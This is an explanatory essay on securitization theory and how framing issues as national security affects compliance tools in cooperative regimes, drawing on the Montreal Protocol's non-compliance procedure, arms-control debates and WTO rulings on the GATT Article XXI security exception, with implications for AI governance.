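# Securitization and the withdrawal of security-framed issues from cooperative regimes

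## What securitization is and what cooperative regimes do

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Scholars of international relations began developing the idea in the late 1980s and have since applied it to migration, drug trafficking, climate change, cyberattacks and artificial intelligence (AI). A cooperative regime is a set of agreed rules, with meetings and staff, through which states manage a shared problem, such as the trade in a dangerous chemical.

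A common claim is that when a government presents an issue as a matter of national security, the issue leaves the technical and cooperative bodies that used to handle it, or stays there under exemptions, and the usual ways of holding states to their promises are lost. This matters for AI because US government agencies increasingly treat AI as a security matter, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If the claim holds, the members of an international agreement on AI could not rely on trade, money or publicity to make one another comply.

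### How the Montreal Protocol handles a rule-breaker

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty under which countries phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, many of them once common in refrigerators, foams and fire extinguishers. By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5 percent of these substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff. The treaty was also the first major environmental agreement with a working procedure for members that break the rules. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, found no other such procedure in operation at the time.

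Each member, or "party", reports every year how much of each controlled substance it produced and consumed, and the secretariat compares the figures with the limits. If a party's figures are too high, the secretariat writes to its government, which has three months to respond. A party can also report itself or raise concerns about another party. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, which sets out the procedure, it must put those concerns in writing with supporting information, and the secretariat has two weeks to forward them to the government in question. An Implementation Committee of ten parties then discusses the case and makes a recommendation, and the Meeting of the Parties, which includes every member, decides.

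The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists three responses that the parties have agreed on. Item A is help with money, training, technology and data collection. Item B is a caution. Item C is the suspension of rights under the treaty, including rights to trade and to receive funding. The list does not prescribe an order, but in practice the parties have begun with help and kept suspension in reserve.

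A procedure of this sort is facilitative, meaning that it offers a noncompliant party advice, money or technical help before any penalty. It can secure compliance with economic tools, which change a party's access to trade, finance, technology or aid, and with reputational tools, which involve publishing, rating or criticizing a party's conduct. A fund that helps parties by paying out can also be used to pressure them if someone threatens to close it.

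Victor's history of the committee's first years contains examples of each. In 1993 the committee invited nine governments to explain why they had persistently failed to report their baseline data, the figures used to measure later cuts under the treaty. Six came, and five parties brought the data or sent it shortly before the meeting. Victor concluded that embarrassment worked where compliance was fairly easy. Harder cases required financial pressure. Mauritania responded almost immediately when the parties threatened to cut its support from the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries pay for compliance. Russia handed over its full baseline data only when the committee made this a condition of approving its compliance plan, and Russia's outside funding depended on that approval. Victor inferred that soft pressure works better when backed by the threat of penalties. The evidence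 stops in 1995, though, and much of it concerns missing paperwork rather than governments with strong reasons to refuse.

The parties declined to give the committee more power. Many developing countries had joined to avoid the trade sanctions that the treaty authorizes against non-members. They did not know exactly how they would meet the treaty's limits, and they were wary of a body that could punish them for falling short.

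Item C was then not used until November 2025, when it was applied to North Korea, as the Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) confirms. The Multilateral Fund had approved $23,569,025 to help the country comply, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6*. In 2019 North Korea nonetheless consumed 72.27 tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a family of chemicals common in refrigeration, against a limit of 70.2. The treaty weights each tonne by the damage it does to ozone. The government submitted a plan to return to compliance, kept to it in 2020 and 2022, and missed it in 2021, 2023 and 2024. It missed the 2021 target by a few hundredths of a tonne. In 2023 it reported producing 24.77 tonnes, when the plan allowed none. After three cautions, the parties suspended all HCFC trade between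 North Korea and other parties until it returns to compliance, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12*.

In this case the security measure came from outside the ozone regime, when the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea over its weapons programmes. The Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025) covers a July meeting at which the two UN agencies responsible for ozone projects in the country called such projects "essentially impossible" under the sanctions. North Korea's representative told the same meeting that the failure lay entirely with those who had politicized ozone cooperation and withheld the help the treaty provides for. That defence is self-serving, and North Korea had also failed to send a revised plan, which required no foreign equipment. But the agencies'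 account supports the part about the projects. The sanctions had blocked the help but left the trade penalty available, so anyone who argues that security treatment disables compliance tools has to specify which tools.

### The theory of securitization

Securitization theory is about cases where somebody calls an issue a threat to national survival, which nobody in that story did with refrigerants. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, gave the theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). By their definition, securitization occurs when an actor uses "a rhetoric of existential threat" and so takes an issue out of normal politics. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* ranks this definition among the most cited.

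The run-up to the 2003 invasion of Iraq contains every element of the theory. The securitizing actor is whoever presents the issue as a threat, in this case President George W. Bush. The threat was the weapons of mass destruction that Saddam Hussein supposedly held ready for use. The referent object, meaning the thing under threat, was the United States. The audience is the people whose agreement the actor needs, and most Americans came to believe the weapons existed. The extraordinary measure was the invasion. Investigators later found no such stock of weapons, but the example still fits because securitization depends on whether the audience accepts the threat, not on whether the threat is real. When the referent object is larger than a state, such as humanity as a whole, scholars speak of macrosecuritization.

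A speech about an existential threat is a securitizing move. It becomes securitization, in the 1998 formula, "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". If a minister calls a technology a danger to the nation and parliament ignores the warning, the minister has made a securitizing move but has not securitized the technology.

Critics regard the audience as the least developed part of the theory. Buzan and colleagues say the argument must gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures legitimate, but they do not explain how to measure resonance. An argument may also have several audiences. *‘Securitization’ revisited* recounts Paul Roe's study of Britain's decision to join the Iraq war, in which Prime Minister Tony Blair failed to win over the public but obtained Parliament's formal agreement. Roe distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate, and in Britain the mandate was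 enough. For a regime that deals in technical rules, the audience that matters may be a few officials and legislators.

The vagueness makes it hard to test what securitization does. One proposal treats a change of policy as the sign that the audience has accepted the threat. But if withdrawal from a regime is the evidence that securitization has happened, then "securitization causes withdrawal" is true by definition. A fair test needs an independent sign of acceptance that comes before the withdrawal, such as a vote, a poll or a court ruling.

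Later scholars, drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and the philosopher Michel Foucault, shifted attention from speeches to routine. They argued that officials also make security through what they choose to monitor, which experts they consult, and which forms and databases they use. On this view, securitization does not require a dramatic break with normal politics. Thierry Balzacq, for instance, drops the requirement that rules be suspended and requires only a "customised policy" against the threat. *‘Securitization’ revisited* argues for combining the two approaches by studying both claims of threat and the practices that put them into effect.

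If securitization happens through routine administrative work, withdrawal is harder to detect. A licensing office might begin to consult the defence ministry on every application, and after a few years the ministry's opinion might decide most of them. A search of leaders' speeches would miss this change because no leader had declared an emergency.

### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

Security language also comes in a milder form. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, adapting a scheme by Mark Rhinard and colleagues, separate two kinds of security framing from ordinary politics:

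| | Threat framing | Risk framing | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue appears as | direct harm to something whose survival is at stake | conditions that could lead to harm | something people can measure, adjust and govern |
| The aim is to | defend against an outside threat | improve governance and resilience | get the most benefit by trading off one good against another |
| It justifies | exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | precaution and safety margins | compromise |

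A government can treat a refrigerant that damages the ozone layer as an ordinary political issue, a risk or a threat. In ordinary politics, it weighs the cost of replacing the refrigerant against the harm from skin cancers and lost crops. Under a risk framing, it limits the refrigerant more tightly than current evidence requires, in case the damage turns out worse than expected. Under a threat framing, it accuses a rival of destroying the ozone layer, classifies its own data and prepares to retaliate. Only the threat framing gives it a reason to avoid the Montreal Protocol's committee, while the risk framing gives it a reason to strengthen the committee.

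Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count risk framing as a form of securitization. The 1998 definition excludes it because it involves neither an existential threat nor an exceptional measure. That narrower definition is better suited to the question of withdrawal. Under the broader one, an ordinary safety standard would count as a securitized issue that stayed in its regime, making the claim about withdrawal look weaker than it is. The difference is easy to miss in official texts because a single document may contain both framings. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI named national security as something AI could harm, but most of its language concerned risk and regulation.

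### Four ways out of a regime

The most open way to take an issue out of a cooperative regime is through a clause in the treaty. A security exception lets a party depart from its obligations in order to protect its security. A scope exclusion keeps military or national security activity outside the agreement from the start. Other parties can usually see when a government invokes an exception, but there may be no record that it relied on an exclusion, because nobody has to invoke one.

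An issue can also pass to another body, as when a defence ministry takes it over from the environment ministry, or the Security Council takes up a matter that a technical agency used to handle. The old regime may keep meeting but have less to decide. The transfer can be partial. The Implementation Committee kept North Korea's case, but the Council's sanctions determined whether any help could arrive.

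Secrecy can make a regime ineffective even if its rules don't change and the issue stays on its agenda. The Montreal procedure relies on figures that governments report about themselves. If a government classified its figures, the secretariat would have nothing to compare with the limits, and the committee could criticize only the missing data.

Finally, governments can block decisions. Where a body acts by consensus, a single objection may be enough. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a reporting service on environmental talks, recorded that the parties to the Montreal Protocol closed their November 2025 meeting late because of a dispute over who would represent the Eastern European states on the Implementation Committee. Five of the committee's ten seats then stayed vacant until an extraordinary meeting filled them in July 2026. This shows that a dispute over a nomination can hold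 up a compliance body, but it is not evidence that security concerns block decisions.

A government with a security reason does not always use one of these exits. Israel reported that it had consumed 4.33 weighted tonnes of HCFCs in 2024, against a limit of 1.6, and gave the war as the reason. It said its defence and health sectors needed the chemicals for critical operations and had no feasible alternative. The Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025) for the November meeting treats this as a routine case. Israel had reported itself and was working on a plan to return to compliance, and the committee asked for the plan by the end of March 2026. Israel had submitted one by July. The quantities were tiny and Israel had little to lose by reporting them, so the case is a poor guide to what a government would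 do over a technology it considered decisive in war. It does rule out the strongest version of the claim, that any appeal to defence needs ends ordinary review.

### The claim in three steps

The common claim combines three separate steps, and each needs its own evidence. The distinction matters in practice because a tool that governments refuse to use needs a different remedy from one that they use without success.

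1. The frame moves the issue. Presenting an issue as a security threat causes it to leave its cooperative regime, or to stay there under exemptions. Treaty texts show which exits governments have built, and the histories of encryption, export controls, and nuclear and biological technology show when governments used them. Text analyses can help date the change of frame. The main difficulty is that dangerous technologies attract both security language and tight control, so the danger itself may explain the withdrawal.

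2. The move makes compliance tools politically unavailable. Once the issue has left, governments will not apply economic or reputational tools, or will not submit to them. The histories bear on this too, as does the record of what governments have done so far in AI forums. Survey experiments, in which researchers show different wordings to randomly chosen groups, can isolate the effect of a security frame on public support for a tool. They reveal much less about how ministers and officials would react.

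3. The tools that remain do not work. Governments still impose sanctions or publish criticism, and the target carries on as before. Statistical studies of sanctions and public criticism bear most directly on this step, because they compare many cases. They share a problem that Victor noticed in the Montreal procedure. A penalty that nobody ever applies may be useless, or it may deter so well that nobody needs to apply it, and a count of the cases in which governments applied it cannot distinguish the two.

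## Theoretical arguments for and against the claim

Most of the reasoning behind the common claim comes from a decades-old debate in international relations about whether states can cooperate on security as they do on trade. Scholars in that debate compare different issues, but the claim is about what happens when governments start to present a single issue as a matter of security. Even if missiles are harder to regulate than tariffs, it doesn't follow that computer chips become harder to regulate once ministers call them a security issue.

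### Why missiles are harder to regulate than tariffs

The usual starting point is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Both cheat if they play only once, but if they expect to keep playing, each can respond to cheating by cheating in later rounds, and the prospect of losing future cooperation may deter both from cheating.

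Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, used the game to work out when states are likely to cooperate. They are more likely to do so when each gains little by cheating and loses little if the other side cheats, when cooperation brings large benefits and its breakdown does serious harm, and when each expects the other to cooperate. Military matters often don't meet these conditions because of the security dilemma, in which what one state does to make itself safer tends to make others less safe.

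Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, attributed the difference between the two kinds of cooperation to how much harm misplaced trust can do and how hard it is to monitor the other side. The lack of a world government can't explain the difference, because states cooperate extensively on trade without one. A country whose partner breaks a promise on tariffs loses some sales and can retaliate the following year, but one whose rival has secretly built a new missile may find out too late to respond. Opponents of SALT II, the 1979 US–Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, stressed how hard it would be to monitor. Lipson also noted that as each side's fear of a pre-emptive strike grew, cooperation on these weapons became more difficult just when both most needed it.

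In later work on security regimes, Jervis gave three more reasons for the difference: many security aims are competitive, mistakes are hard to recover from, and states have trouble judging how much security they have or need. He found a working security regime in the Concert of Europe, under which the great powers of the early nineteenth century held back because they expected the others to do the same. He did not count US–Soviet relations in the early 1980s as a regime, because the rules the two sides followed merely reflected their power and interests at the time. An agreement could fail this demanding standard and still limit weapons for as long as those interests lasted.

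Concern about relative gains may also lead a state to turn down an agreement that benefits both parties, because its rival would benefit more. A trading partner's rapid growth makes it a good customer, but a rival can spend its new wealth on weapons. This concern most affects facilitative tools. The Multilateral Fund could pay developing countries to replace refrigerants because no donor feared how they would use better refrigeration equipment. A government that regards the recipient as a military rival has reason to refuse such help, even where it is the cheapest way to secure compliance.

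### Managing compliance or enforcing it

These arguments explain why states may not reach an agreement. Two explanations of why states keep the agreements they do reach have dominated the literature since the 1990s.

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They assume that states generally tend to comply, but admit that nobody can verify this statistically, since it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They defend the assumption by arguing that officials don't have time to reassess the advantages and disadvantages of every obligation, so bureaucracies tend to follow the rule. They add that negotiators have already written their governments' interests into the treaty, and that officials accept that treaties bind them.

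According to the managerial school, states mostly fail to comply because the treaty is ambiguous, because they lack the money or expertise to carry it out, or because the social and economic changes it requires take time. The proposed remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing. If a government still falls short, the others keep asking it to explain itself until it runs out of excuses and must either conform or openly defy the rule.

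Its best security example is the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood 700 kilometres from the border and pointed across Siberia. Soviet officials said for years that it tracked objects in space, but they eventually acknowledged the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. The United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty. A dispute about nuclear defences was therefore handled through complaint and explanation, much as a dispute about refrigerants would be. But Washington had also applied pressure by making progress on future arms agreements depend on the outcome.

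Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with their treaties but deny that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut rehearsals. She counts about as few wrong notes at concerts there as in a rival district that has kept up its spending on music, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may simply have switched to easier music. Similarly, if states sign only treaties they would find easy to keep, compliance will be high whether or not anyone enforces them.

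A deep agreement requires states to depart a long way from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues model two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent when they don't cooperate. If a treaty cuts tariffs by 5 percent, each country can deter cheating by threatening to suspend cooperation for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently can sustain a cut of at most 37.19 percent when the countries discount future benefits at about 5 percent a period. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but in general a violator must lose at least as much from the penalty as it would gain from the violation, though the penalty need not match the harm to the victim.

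Downs and colleagues note that SALT II limited launchers but left room for the two sides' nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. They also cite two 1994 analyses suggesting that the Montreal Protocol's early cuts went little further than countries would have gone anyway. This weakens the protocol as a model for AI, since its gentle procedure may have worked because the parties were not giving up much, at least in the early years.

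Some arms control agreements are also hard to reconcile with the argument of Downs and colleagues. A 1987 treaty eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and later agreements cut conventional forces in Europe and long-range nuclear weapons, all without provisions for enforcement. They reply that these cuts look deep only by comparison with the plans of a Soviet system that was about to disappear. This may be right for the later agreements, but it is less convincing for the missile treaty, which the two governments signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

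The two schools also disagree about why rules on oil tankers succeeded. For more than twenty years governments tried to limit how much oil tankers discharged at sea, with little effect. In 1978 they began to require separate ballast tanks instead, and compliance rose to nearly 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes stress that an inspector can easily see whether a ship has the tanks, while Downs and colleagues stress that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day. Detection and punishment improved together, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

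### An invented example

A simple inequality shows how the two are connected. Suppose a country has signed an agreement to limit a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses. It complies if

G < p(E + R)

where G is its gain from cheating, p is the chance that the other parties detect the cheating, E is the economic penalty it then expects, and R is the loss to its reputation. The numbers below are invented, and their units are arbitrary.

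| Situation | G | p | E | R | p(E + R) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest gain, modest penalty | 2 | 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | complies |
| Large gain, same penalty | 20 | 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | cheats |
| Large gain, severe penalty | 20 | 0.8 | 30 | 1 | 24.8 | complies |
| Large gain, severe penalty, weaker detection | 20 | 0.5 | 30 | 1 | 15.5 | cheats |

In the second row, better inspection would not help, because even certain detection would bring an expected loss of only 4, against a gain of 20. Publicity would not be enough unless it made the reputational loss more than 22 times as large. Only a much heavier economic penalty restores compliance, and only while detection remains likely. With E at 30, p must stay above roughly 0.65.

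E is the penalty the country expects rather than the one written in the treaty. A penalty of 60 that the other parties would impose half the time counts as 30. The two failures in the common claim therefore affect the inequality differently. If a tool is politically unavailable, the other parties will not use it, so E falls towards zero. If it is ineffective, they use it, but G still exceeds E.

Chayes and Chayes would object that the inequality describes only the rare government that calculates. It leaves out habit, a sense of obligation and confusion, and it doesn't account for countries that want to comply but can't. This objection is strong for a small country with an overworked environment ministry, but weaker for a major power considering a technology it believes could decide a war, because such a decision is among the most likely to reach leaders who do calculate.

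### Why a bad reputation may stay where a state earned it

Publicity could make up for weak economic penalties if R were large. Much of the theory of cooperation assumes that it is. Downs and Jones call reputation the "linchpin" of the standard account of how states cooperate without a central authority. In that account, a state that breaks one promise finds it harder to make others, so a state that breaks a promise about technology might also lose allies and trade deals.

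Downs and Jones doubt that breaching one agreement damages a state's reputation so widely. They argue that a state has several reputations, and that its partners learn from a breach mainly about agreements that the state values similarly and that put similar burdens on it. A government that files its ozone data late because it has too few staff gives its allies no evidence about whether it would defend them. Lipson attributes the same pattern to separate bureaucracies handling separate regimes. Trade officials who deal with one another year after year build strong ties within trade, but those ties do little to connect trade with arms control.

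The legal scholar Andrew Guzman treats reputation as central to why states obey international law, but expects it to matter least where stakes are highest, as in arms agreements. The legal scholar Rachel Brewster asks whose reputation is at risk, because a leader may take the gain from cheating and leave a successor to deal with the distrust, and a new government may escape some of the blame for what the last one did.

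Reputation did seem to matter in 1989, when Japan, a major buyer of ivory, accepted a ban on the ivory trade even though the treaty on endangered species allowed it to opt out. The head of Japan's environment agency said the government wanted to avoid isolation, and the treaty's members had hinted that they would not hold their next conference in Kyoto if Japan refused. But Chayes and Chayes report that the United States had also hinted at trade sanctions. Ivory was hardly a vital interest, so Japan had little to gain from opting out and risked both sanctions and its reputation by doing so.

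### What a security frame does to each term

A security frame can change every term in the inequality, and it can change each of them in either direction.

Framing an issue as a security matter tends to raise the gain leaders see in cheating. Officials who had considered only a technology's commercial value begin to consider its military value too. Relative gains also become a reason to cheat, because falling behind a rival now looks dangerous as well as expensive. But if the danger is an accident or a terrorist attack that would also hurt the cheater, the same framing lowers the gain.

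Securitization can make violations harder or easier to detect, depending on whether it brings secrecy or inspection. During the 1980s the US Defense Department set up a legal unit to check that tests of space-based missile defences complied with the ABM Treaty. The unit usually concluded that they did, often because of design limits that outsiders could not necessarily observe. Its rules were classified, and no Soviet lawyer had seen them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted similar assurances from Moscow. But some security regimes monitor their members far more closely than the Montreal Protocol, which relies on governments' own figures. Dai notes that the nuclear non-proliferation regime includes both routine and special inspections.

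The economic penalty is the term that matters most for the common claim, and it is where the theory supports the claim least. Governments that see a breach as a threat to themselves are often more willing to punish it. Chayes and Chayes expect states to demand stricter compliance with security treaties because so much is at stake. They point out that American pressure in the 1970s ended programmes in South Korea and Taiwan to build plants for reprocessing nuclear fuel, which can yield material for bombs. In the early 1990s Japan apparently refused to consider aid to North Korea or investment there until the dispute over its nuclear programme was settled. In these cases, governments used economic and political tools on a matter that everyone involved treated as one of security. This willingness has limits, however. American presidents sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet arms control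 violations without seriously moving to withdraw from the treaties.

Punishment may still fail to deter cheating even when a security frame makes the economic tool more available. Suppose, in the invented example, that the frame raises the expected penalty from 30 to 45 but also doubles the gain from cheating, from 20 to 40. With p at 0.8 and R at 1, the expected loss is 36.8, which is less than the gain, so a country that complied before the frame changed now cheats.

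Security framing may also leave a government with fewer penalties to threaten. A government that has already stopped selling advanced equipment to a rival on security grounds cannot threaten to stop selling it. Governments also have a reason to keep penalties light from the start. Downs and colleagues argue that trade negotiators set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that their own leaders can break the rules when domestic pressure is intense. A government that expects to need a security exemption has the same motive to keep penalties low for everyone.

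A security frame gives a violator an excuse that can protect its reputation. If other governments accept that it faced an emergency, they learn little from the breach about how it will behave in normal times. Its own public may even admire its defiance. But Chayes and Chayes argue that a clear breach of a fundamental security treaty would provoke a hostile reaction "across the board", not just on the weapons concerned. That prediction conflicts with the idea that a state's conduct on one issue affects its reputation only on that issue. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk is only a weak test of the prediction, because Washington linked the radar to other arms agreements but not to everything else.

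### Whether the stakes or the words do the work

The security frame, which has so far been treated as a cause, could instead be a symptom. Governments may describe nuclear weapons as a security matter, and guard them closely, simply because the weapons can destroy cities. If so, persuading ministers to describe them differently would not change any of the numbers in the table.

In Jervis's account of security regimes, cooperation depends on how far the parties' interests conflict. Some security issues involve less conflict than some economic ones, but conflict is more common in the security cases that scholars choose to study.

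Goddard and Krebs, political scientists who admire much of securitization theory, argue that it has never properly explained how words produce their effects. They note that the US military has repeatedly called climate change a security problem without persuading those who deny that it is happening. Both neoconservatives and structural realists in the United States insisted for decades that conflict with China was inevitable, yet for about 25 years American politicians mostly discussed China as an opportunity. The warnings were not new when the view of China as a threat began to spread, so language alone cannot explain the shift. Even when an audience accepts that an issue is a matter of security, the issue does not automatically take priority over all others. Goddard and Krebs observe that if it did, states would spend money only on security.

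This objection is serious, but the words still matter because governments have to estimate G. Jervis lists the difficulty of judging one's own security among the reasons why security regimes are rare. The more uncertain the estimate, the more argument can change it. The atomic bomb was clearly a weapon in 1945, however officials described it, but when a technology's military value is still disputed, their descriptions partly determine how valuable it appears.

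Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, takes a middle position, building on work by the political scientist Tom Casier. Officials choose whether to treat an issue as vital or routine, but some features of the issue make one choice easier to sustain. An issue tends to stay routine when many firms and agencies deal with one another constantly over practical problems, and tends to become a matter of national survival when a few leaders decide everything at a distance from the other side. Casier, writing in 2020, gave the example of trade and energy between the European Union and Russia, which continued while relations over security grew worse. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU deliberately cut much of the trade. Routine contacts had protected economic cooperation from hostile language, but they did not protect it from the war and the sanctions that followed.

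A case in which the frame changed but the danger did not would help separate the two explanations. The climate diplomacy of the Pacific islands, which He and Feng (2026) discuss in *Strategic desecuritization under asymmetry*, comes close. In the Boe Declaration of 2018, the region's governments presented climate change as a threat to their security. He and Feng argue that a security frame brings weaker states attention, recognition and money, but can also draw in stronger powers with security aims of their own. The weaker states may then lose control of the agenda, which He and Feng call a security trap.

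Desecuritization is the return of an issue from security treatment to ordinary politics. He and Feng describe a remedy they call strategic desecuritization, which means narrowing the security frame while insisting that the problem is as urgent as ever. They trace this change through the Blue Pacific Ocean of Peace Declaration of 2025 and the Pacific Resilience Facility, a regional fund for coping with climate change and disasters. The seas were still rising, so a fall in the danger cannot explain the change of frame.

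If He and Feng are right, governments themselves believe that the frame has consequences, since they make an effort to change it. However, the case illustrates this argument without testing it, because competition among the outside powers changed over the same years and may have mattered more than the islands' choice of words. The case also does not show that dropping a security frame makes anyone comply with an agreement. It does suggest that the states with the least power to enforce an agreement may have the most to lose from a frame that encourages great powers to take charge.

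### How a security frame can start cooperation

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that treating an issue as a matter of national security can also lead states to cooperate, whereas the common claim is that it leads them away from cooperation. A government can direct its own ministries more easily than it can persuade a hundred other governments to sign an agreement, so states may first act alone against a shared danger and then seek agreement on the parts they cannot handle by themselves. They give the example of biological weapons, writing that states gave up their programmes for reasons of national security and negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention afterwards.

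They see similar openings in AI. A government worried about biological attacks might require AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten checks on orders for dangerous DNA sequences. This would protect its own citizens, but it would also make everyone else safer. Even rivalry can have this effect. If the United States made its AI companies guard their most advanced models against theft by China, it would also keep those models from terrorists.

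In all these cases, the inequality's term for the gain from cheating is low. A state that fears losing control of a dangerous technology has little to gain by secretly handling it carelessly. The argument therefore works for safeguards that a state would want whatever its rivals did, which are shallow commitments in the sense used by Downs and colleagues. It does not apply to a promise to forgo a military advantage, where a state gives up something it wants and has to trust that its rival has done the same.

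Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that a security frame can also undermine cooperation. States that see AI mainly as a contest may invest more in it, take less care and find agreement harder. In the extreme case, one might attack another's data centres to stop it from gaining a decisive lead. They also cite Nathan Sears's historical finding that great-power rivalry is the main reason attempts to treat a danger as a threat to all humanity have failed. In their view, the outcome depends on what governments identify as the threat. A government that fears an engineered disease has a reason to want other countries' laboratories under the same rules as its own, while one that fears a rival country has a reason to want those rules to bind only that rival.

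## How treaty law exempts security measures from review

A government that sees a rival as the threat still has treaty obligations, and whether it can set them aside depends partly on the treaty's wording. The best-documented security exception is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that still governs trade in goods among members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Members promise not to discriminate between one another's goods and to keep tariffs within agreed ceilings, but Article XXI lets them break those promises to protect their security. Rulings on the article show which security claims adjudicators accept, but reveal little about why governments make such claims or how often the claims go unchallenged.

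### Article XXI clause by clause

The text, which Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025) reprint in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, has three paragraphs. Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold any information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. It sets no further condition, so a government can rely on it in peacetime and for any product.

Paragraph (b) lets a member protect those interests by any action "which it considers necessary", as long as the action fits one of three circumstances:

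- (i) it relates to fissionable materials, which fuel reactors and bombs, or to the materials they come from;
- (ii) it relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment;
- (iii) the member takes it in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

Paragraph (c) covers actions members take under their United Nations Charter obligations to maintain peace and security. It allows them to carry out Security Council sanctions, such as those on North Korea, without breaking trade law.

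The WTO agreements on services and intellectual property contain almost the same exception. The services agreement also requires members to tell a WTO council, as fully as possible, about the security measures they take and when those measures end.

Most of the legal argument concerns the words "which it considers". If they apply to the whole of paragraph (b), a member only has to declare that an emergency exists and that its action is necessary, and nobody can contradict it. Lawyers call such a clause self-judging.

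### The test from the Russian transit case

The WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first panel report to interpret Article XXI. It followed a complaint by Ukraine. From January 2016, Russia had required Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan by road or rail to detour through Belarus, and that July it banned the transit of many goods. Russia argued that once it had invoked Article XXI, the panel had no power to review the restrictions any further. It did not try to defend them under the ordinary trade rules. The United States, a third party in the case, said there were no legal criteria for judging a country's use of the article.

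The panel disagreed. It reasoned that there would have been no point in listing the three circumstances if members could decide for themselves whether one of them existed. A war or an emergency is a fact that outsiders can check. The panel found support in the negotiations of 1947, when the American delegate warned that an exception for any measure relating to security "would permit anything under the sun". Another delegate said it would be better to give up the whole project than to let countries escape their obligations on the pretext of security.

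A later panel, in a dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia, set out the resulting test for the emergency clause as four questions:

1. Was there a war or other emergency in international relations? The panel decides this for itself.
2. Did the member act while it lasted? The panel decides this too.
3. Has the member explained which essential security interests it is protecting? It may choose them, but only in good faith, and it must explain more the further the situation is from armed conflict.
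4. Is it at least plausible that the measure protects those interests?

If all four answers are yes, the member alone decides whether the measure is necessary. An emergency can be armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes count only if they raise defence or public-order concerns.

Russia won under this test. It was so unwilling to discuss the conflict that it called it a "hypothetical question", but the panel found even this "minimally satisfactory" because the UN General Assembly had already recognized an armed conflict. The test therefore leaves a government close to war almost free to act but requires one in a commercial dispute to justify its measures.

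When members met to adopt the report in April 2019, Russia praised it as well balanced, even though the panel had rejected Russia's main argument. The European Union, Canada, Mexico and Turkey welcomed it. Australia accepted review but stressed that panels owe governments considerable deference. China had earlier told the panel that it could review Russia's claim, though with "extreme caution". The United States called the report seriously flawed and complained that the panel had made Russia's case for it. American officials also noted that the EU, Canada and others had taken the American view when their own security measures were challenged, which suggests that governments' positions on review depend partly on who is complaining.

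### Rulings on Saudi Arabia and the United States

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, accusing it of supporting terrorism. A pirate broadcaster called beoutQ then began to retransmit the programmes of beIN, a Qatari sports network. Saudi lawyers would not represent beIN because of official measures against expressing sympathy for Qatar. Saudi prosecutors took no action against beoutQ.

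Under the panel's 2020 report, a government cannot justify every measure by citing security, even in an acknowledged emergency. The panel accepted that there was an emergency and that keeping Saudi lawyers away from a Qatari client could plausibly serve a policy of ending all contact with Qataris. It found no such link for the failure to prosecute beoutQ. Football bodies such as FIFA and UEFA had already supplied evidence, so prosecutors would not have needed to deal with any Qatari, and the piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries.

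The American defence failed at the first question. In 2018 the United States imposed duties of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, citing national security. It told the panels that they could not review its decision. According to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), it added only in its closing statements that it had acted in an emergency. In December 2022 the panel on China's complaint found no war or emergency and held the duties unjustified (WTO 2022). Norway, Switzerland and Turkey won parallel cases. The Office of the United States Trade Representative "strongly" rejected the rulings and denied that the WTO had any authority to second-guess a member on security (USTR 2022).

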